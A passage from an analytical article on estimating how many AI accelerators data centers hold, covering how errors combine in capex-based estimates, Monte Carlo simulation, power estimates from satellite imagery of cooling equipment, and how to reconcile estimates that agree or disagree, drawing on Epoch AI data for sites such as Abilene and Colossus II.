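| Meta, bought in 2024 | $39.2 billion capex | 697,000 | 397,000 | 1.76 | AI part of the hardware |
| New Carlisle, 16 buildings | $11 billion announced | 1.87 million | 1.04 million | 1.80 | Chip price used for whole systems |

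The independent counts vary in quality. The owners published the counts for the two supercomputers and CoreWeave, but SpaceX has confirmed only part of the Colossus total. Abilene's 400,000 is the site's design capacity, and Meta's 397,000 is Omdia's estimate of its Nvidia and AMD purchases. The counts for Fairwater and New Carlisle come from estimates of their power. Epoch AI estimates that Fairwater had about 450,000 H100-equivalents in April 2026. That is about 178,000 Blackwells at the Colossus II rate of 2.53 H100-equivalents per GPU, presumably all in the first data center.

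Half of the estimates are off by a factor of 1.8 or more, and the two worst by a factor of more than three. Most of the large misses come from one badly wrong step rather than several small errors. A better choice of spending figure would have prevented some of them. For CoreWeave and SpaceX, the balance-sheet lines for computing equipment gave counts within 5% of the independent counts.

### Errors that average out and errors that don't

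Some errors are as likely to raise the count as to lower it, so they shrink as an analyst adds up more quarters or more sites. A payment made in January instead of December only moves chips from one year to the next. Estimating GPUs from SpaceX's AI capex, for instance, gave too few for 2023 to 2025 and too many for early 2026, but nearly the right total. Errors in the site share cancel within a company, because money wrongly assigned to one site is missing from another.

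Other errors push the count the same way every time, and more data of the same kind doesn't help.

| Source of error | Effect on the count | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips missing from capex | Too low | Add capacity from rental contracts |
| Cash capex of a fast-growing company | Too low | Add the rise in unpaid bills |
| Standard hardware share for a company that rents its buildings | Too low | Use a share close to 100% |
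| Old price after component costs have risen | Too high | Use a price from the months of purchase |
| Ordinary servers counted as AI hardware | Too high | Estimate and subtract them |
| Chip price applied to spending on whole systems | Too high | Use the cluster price |

Rented chips are the hardest of these to correct for. According to SpaceX's *S-1/A*, higher cloud computing costs were one reason for the AI division's larger loss in 2025. These are running costs, so an analyst can't find the rented GPUs by studying SpaceX's capex more carefully. The omission matters only if the analyst is counting the chips SpaceX uses rather than the chips it owns.

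### How the errors in a product combine

In the earlier worked calculation, the company spent $50 billion and put 40% of it into one site. Servers and networking made up 65% of the site's cost. If 80% of that hardware spending is for AI, at $50,000 per accelerator, the estimate is 208,000 accelerators.

Each input has an error factor *f*, chosen so that the true value has a 90% chance of being between the estimate divided by *f* and the estimate multiplied by *f*. For a site share of 40%, a factor of 1.3 gives a range of 31% to 52%. Timing also has a factor, because some of the spending pays for chips that arrived before the period or will arrive after it.

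The inputs multiply, so their errors do too. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. Suppose the errors are independent and lognormal, which means that the logarithm of each one follows a bell curve. The combined factor *F* is then given by:

(ln *F*)² = (ln *f*₁)² + (ln *f*₂)² + … + (ln *f*ₙ)²

The next table uses illustrative factors for the five inputs. The last column gives the combined factor if the analyst knew that input exactly.

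| Input | Error factor | (ln *f*)² | Part of the total | Combined factor without this error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site share | 1.30 | 0.069 | 31% | 1.48 |
| Price | 1.30 | 0.069 | 31% | 1.48 |
| AI part of hardware | 1.20 | 0.033 | 15% | 1.55 |
| Timing | 1.20 | 0.033 | 15% | 1.55 |
| Hardware share | 1.15 | 0.020 | 9% | 1.57 |
| All five | 1.60 | 0.224 | 100% | |

The square root of 0.224 is 0.473, and *e* to the power of 0.473 is 1.60. The 90% range is therefore about 130,000 to 334,000 accelerators.

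If all five inputs were off by their full factors in the same direction, the factors would multiply to 2.8, and the range would be 74,000 to 582,000 chips. If the errors are independent, the chance that all five are at least that large in a given direction is about one in three million. A factor of 2.8 gives the right 90% range only if a single mistake causes all five errors.

Because the errors are squared when they are combined, the largest ones account for most of the total. Knowing either the site share or the price exactly would narrow the combined factor from 1.60 to 1.48, and knowing both would narrow it to 1.34. Knowing the hardware share exactly would narrow it only to 1.57. The error in the price is often easier to reduce than the error in the site share, because the type of chip and the date of purchase explain much of the variation in price. Reducing the error in the site share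 requires either a budget for the site or financial accounts that cover a small enough part of the company.

These priorities depend on the company. For an in-house chip, the price might have an error factor of two, which raises the combined factor to 2.22. Learning the exact site share would then lower it only to 2.12, so the analyst should work on the price first.

Errors in the price matter so much for totals because an analyst would probably use the same price for every site. By the same arithmetic, if ten sites of similar size each had an independent error factor of 1.6, their total would have a factor of about 1.16. If the price error is common to all ten and only the other errors are independent, the factor for the total is 1.34, and adding more sites could never bring it below 1.3.

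### Simulation and correlated inputs

In Monte Carlo sampling, a program draws a random value for each input, calculates the chip count, and repeats this thousands of times. The 5th and 95th percentiles of the results are the limits of the 90% range. In this example, 10,000 draws would usually give limits within 1% of those from the formula.

Sampling is more useful when the formula's assumptions fail. For instance, a lognormal distribution for AI's share of the hardware, centered on 80% with a factor of 1.2, puts about 2% of the draws above 100%, which is impossible. A program can reject those draws. It can also draw a chip type first and then use that type's price and power together.

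Epoch AI used 1,000 simulations to test its finding that the computing capacity of the largest AI data center grows 3.3-fold a year. The formula wouldn't work here, because an error in one site's capacity can change which site held the record. Each simulation randomly changed the sites' capacities and opening dates, identified the record holders again, and fitted a new trend. The middle 90% of the results ranged from 2.3-fold to 5.1-fold a year. Epoch AI calls this an illustrative range, not a true confidence interval.

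A simulation reflects only the uncertainty its author includes. Epoch AI used 10,000 draws for CoreWeave's 2025 purchases and got an error factor of only 1.04, partly because every draw assumed that CoreWeave bought the same mix of chips as other customers. For CoreWeave's whole stock at the end of 2025, the range was 507,000 to 534,000 GPUs, but the figures in Epoch AI's own description add up to roughly 576,000. A mistake in the description or the arithmetic can therefore matter more than all the uncertainty in the simulation.

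Correlated inputs can make the range wider or narrower. For each pair of inputs, the formula gains another term:

2 × *ρ* × ln *f*₁ × ln *f*₂

Here *ρ* is the correlation between the two errors' effects on the count. It is positive if the errors tend to push the count in the same direction. In the example, the combined factor rises from 1.60 to 1.93 if every pair has a correlation of 0.25, and to 2.23 if every pair has a correlation of 0.5.

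An analyst who overestimates a company's focus on AI might set both the AI part of its hardware and the share of its spending that goes to its main AI site too high. A correlation of 0.5 between those two errors alone would raise the factor to 1.68. An analyst who defines hardware too broadly might include extra equipment in both the hardware share and the price. Those two errors partly cancel, because the first raises the chip count and the second lowers it. A correlation of −0.5 between them would lower the factor to 1.54.

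### Estimating chips from power

An analyst can avoid the accounts altogether by estimating how much power the site's computers use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* points out that the large chillers these sites need are hard to hide. Epoch AI's method has four steps:

1. Identify the type of cooling equipment on a satellite image, and count the units and their fans. This works best with images that have a resolution of 30 centimeters per pixel or better.
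2. Estimate the capacity of each unit from features such as the number and diameter of its fans and the floor space it takes up. Epoch AI derived these relationships from the specifications of hundreds of cooling products.
3. Multiply by the number of units, and divide by an allowance for heat from lighting and power supplies. The result is the IT power.
4. Divide the IT power by the watts needed per chip.

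A building at Google's Omaha site has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. Epoch AI's model estimates their total cooling capacity at 210.5 megawatts. A permit for the building lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute, which converts to 211.7 megawatts, so the model was off by less than 1%.

Permits also help when no cooling equipment is visible yet. Data centers normally need an air quality permit for their diesel backup generators, and the application gives the number of generators and their capacity. Their combined capacity often matches the site's peak power, but the largest AI data centers increasingly have much less backup. Permits describe plans, which can change, while images show what the company has installed.

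Colossus II allows a check of the whole method, from equipment to GPUs. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) counted 121 air-cooled chillers on an image from September 2025, enough to cool about 200 megawatts. At 2,080 watts per GPU, that would support 96,000 GB200s, 13% fewer than the 110,000 in SpaceX's filing. xAI may have added cooling before the cluster opened.

Counting a site's cooling equipment shows how many chips it can run, which can differ from how many it holds. In September 2025, xAI removed some of the chillers at the first Colossus site while it was adding cooling towers. Epoch AI lowered its estimate of the site's capacity from 276,000 to 209,000 H100-equivalents, then restored the higher figure for November, though the GPUs were probably in the building throughout. Capex can instead overstate how many chips a site holds, because it can include chips bought before there is a building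 ready for them.

### How accurate are the power estimates?

Epoch AI reports that 80% of its IT power estimates should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Where it could compare the cooling model with another figure, such as one based on a known number of chips, the model gave between 77% and 118% of that figure. Epoch AI had adjusted the model using the same reference data, which weakens this test, and the largest error was greater before the adjustment. Elsewhere, Epoch AI puts the largest difference at a factor of 1.5, perhaps from before the adjustment. In principle the error could reach a factor of two, because a cooling unit's capacity depends on how fast its fans run.

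Misidentifying the equipment can cause a much larger error. Epoch AI first analyzed Fairwater in Wisconsin with its model for evaporative cooling towers and got 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. It later learned that the units were air-cooled condensers. The 178,000 Blackwell chips estimated for the first data center would need about 370 megawatts, so if both figures describe the same building, the 1.5-gigawatt estimate was about four times too high.

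If errors followed a lognormal distribution with 80% of them within a factor of 1.4, a fourfold error would occur less than once in a million estimates. The published factor therefore covers ordinary uncertainty about fan speeds and overheads, but not the chance of a mistake like this one. The 1.6 in the spending example likewise doesn't allow for mistaking a construction budget for the cost of a whole site.

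Even ordinary errors can affect comparisons between sites. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts New Carlisle first, at 1,037 megawatts, and Colossus II second, at 946. If both estimates had independent errors of the usual size, Colossus II would be the larger site about 40% of the time.

### Putting both methods on the same scale

The factor of 1.4 for power is less of an improvement over the 1.6 for spending than it appears, because the 1.4 covers 80% of cases and the 1.6 covers 90%. On a bell curve, the middle 80% lies within 1.28 standard deviations of the center and the middle 90% within 1.645. To convert an 80% factor to a 90% factor, an analyst therefore multiplies its logarithm by 1.645 ÷ 1.28, or about 1.28.

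| Estimate | 80% factor | 90% factor |
|---|---|---|
| IT power of a site | 1.40 | 1.54 |
| Computing capacity of record-holding sites | 1.30 | 1.40 |
| Computing capacity of other sites | 1.50 | 1.68 |
| Accelerators from spending, in the example | 1.45 | 1.60 |

The two middle rows use Epoch AI's factors for capacity in H100-equivalents. The factors are lower for record-holding sites because Epoch AI has researched those sites more thoroughly and companies have often published more about them.

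When both factors cover 90% of cases, power is only slightly more accurate than spending. Converting power to a number of chips also requires the watts per chip, which depend on the chip type. The next table treats the power needs of two different chips as the limits of a 90% range and combines that uncertainty with the factor of 1.54 for IT power.

| What the analyst knows | Error factor for watts per chip | Error factor for the chip count |
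|---|---|---|
| The chips are B200s or B300s | 1.04 | 1.54 |
| The chips are between an H100 and a B300 in power | 1.24 | 1.62 |
| The chips are between a Trainium2 and a B200 in power | 1.55 | 1.85 |

Estimating from power therefore gives a somewhat better count than estimating from spending if the analyst knows the chip type, and about the same or worse if not. The comparison is rough because the factors in the spending example are illustrative, while Epoch AI based its factor for power partly on checks against real sites. Power has a clearer advantage when the company discloses it, as Oracle did with the 618 megawatts at Abilene, because disclosure nearly eliminates the largest error.

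Chip type can remain uncertain even where the power is well known. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* (2026) estimates that Google's Omaha site uses four models of TPU. Chip type also affects how much computing capacity a site has per megawatt. A Huawei site in Inner Mongolia has 170 megawatts of IT power and 81,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). It therefore has 476 H100-equivalents per megawatt, compared with about 1,240 at Abilene.

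### Combining two estimates

Suppose satellite images suggest that the site in the spending example has 350 megawatts of IT power. That would run 168,000 B200s, with an error factor of about 1.6 after allowing for the chip type. Spending gave 208,000, also with a factor of 1.6. Because the two are equally uncertain, the best combined estimate is their geometric mean:

√(208,000 × 168,000) ≈ 187,000

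If the two estimates have independent errors, combining them divides the logarithm of the error factor by √2, so the factor falls to 1.39 and the range becomes 134,000 to 261,000. For estimates with different error factors *f*, the analyst averages the logarithms of the counts, weighting each by 1 ÷ (ln *f*)². Both estimates must refer to the same date and the same chips, either all those the company has bought or only those in use.

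The errors in the spending and power estimates are rarely fully independent, mainly because both estimates depend on chip type. In Epoch AI's cost model, a B300 needs 53% more power than an H100 and also costs 53% more. An analyst who mistook a B300 site for an H100 site would therefore count 53% too many GPUs by either method, so the two estimates could agree and both be wrong.

Dividing the hardware spending by the IT power gives a cost per watt, which can help identify the chips. A figure near $26 suggests Nvidia's Hopper or Blackwell systems, whereas TPUv7 systems may cost only about $15 per watt. The cost per watt can't be used to distinguish an H100 from a B200, and an error in the spending or the power could produce either figure.

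### When agreement means little

When two estimates share an input, their agreement doesn't show that the input is right. Epoch AI calculates each site's capital cost by multiplying the site's estimated power by a fixed rate, so that cost can't be used to check the power estimate at all. Company-level estimates based on Nvidia's revenue are partly independent of capex, but Epoch AI adjusted Meta's share to fit Meta's capex.

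Two estimates may share a source without it being obvious. *Estimates of GPU or equivalent resources of large AI players* uses Nvidia's disclosure that one indirect customer accounted for about 19% of its revenue in fiscal 2024, and takes that customer to be Microsoft. Bloomberg's analysts also put Microsoft's share at 19%. If they relied on the same disclosure, their figure adds little support to the first estimate.

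Epoch AI's site and ownership data also depend on each other. Epoch AI infers the chips at many sites from what the owner is known to have bought, but its ownership figures for xAI, and some of those for Amazon, come from its analysis of those companies' sites. Epoch AI says it avoids circular reasoning by using only the parts of the ownership data that are independent of its site analysis. Anyone comparing the two datasets would have to do the same.

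An error can also make two estimates agree. To check its estimate of 781,000 H100-equivalents for CoreWeave, Epoch AI calculated that Abilene had 864 H100-equivalents per megawatt. Applied to CoreWeave's 850 megawatts, this gave 734,000, only 6% lower. But the match depended on using 590 megawatts for Abilene, which appears to be its total power rather than its IT power. With the IT power of 412 megawatts, the ratio is about 1,240 per megawatt and the result for CoreWeave is 1.05 million, 35% above Epoch AI's estimate. A gap like this is expected, because Abilene has only Blackwells and about half of CoreWeave's GPUs are older.

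Agreement between estimates is more convincing when they are based on different physical equipment. At Colossus II in June 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the cooling could support about 850 megawatts of IT power and the gas turbines about 900. The GPUs in SpaceX's filing, including the planned expansion, would need about 946 megawatts. Cleanview, which tracks data center projects, puts the site's own generating capacity at about 1,300 megawatts, which would support about 930 megawatts of IT power at a peak PUE of 1.4. Both turbine estimates are based on the same machines, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than two. The cooling and the filing are separate evidence, although the turbines and cooling set only an upper limit on the GPUs in use.

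### When the estimates disagree

Before averaging two estimates, an analyst should check whether they differ by more than their errors can explain. If two independent estimates each have a 90% chance of being within a factor of 1.6 of the true value, they should be within a factor of 1.94 of each other 90% of the time, because the logarithm of the factor is multiplied by √2. The threshold is lower when some of the errors don't apply.

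At Abilene, the reported $40 billion implies 739,000 GPUs, but 824 megawatts would run only 396,000 B200s, a difference of a factor of 1.87. The order was for one AI site, which removes most of the uncertainty about the site share and the AI part of the hardware. The count is for the completed order, so timing adds no uncertainty. The remaining uncertainties, a factor of 1.3 for price and 1.15 for hardware share, combine to a factor of only 1.35, and Oracle's disclosure makes the power fairly certain. The gap therefore points to a mistake about what the $40 billion covers. Taking the geometric mean of the two estimates would have given 541,000 GPUs, more than the site has the power to run.

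Adding up the power of a company's known sites can also miss many of its chips, while its capex includes hardware at sites that outsiders haven't found. Epoch AI estimates that its data center database covers 46% of the world's AI computing capacity in use, with a 90% confidence interval of 30 to 79%. The Federation of American Scientists notes in *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* that public listings of data centers vary in completeness and accuracy, and that images provide an independent check on them. However, someone has to find a site before images can be used to check it.
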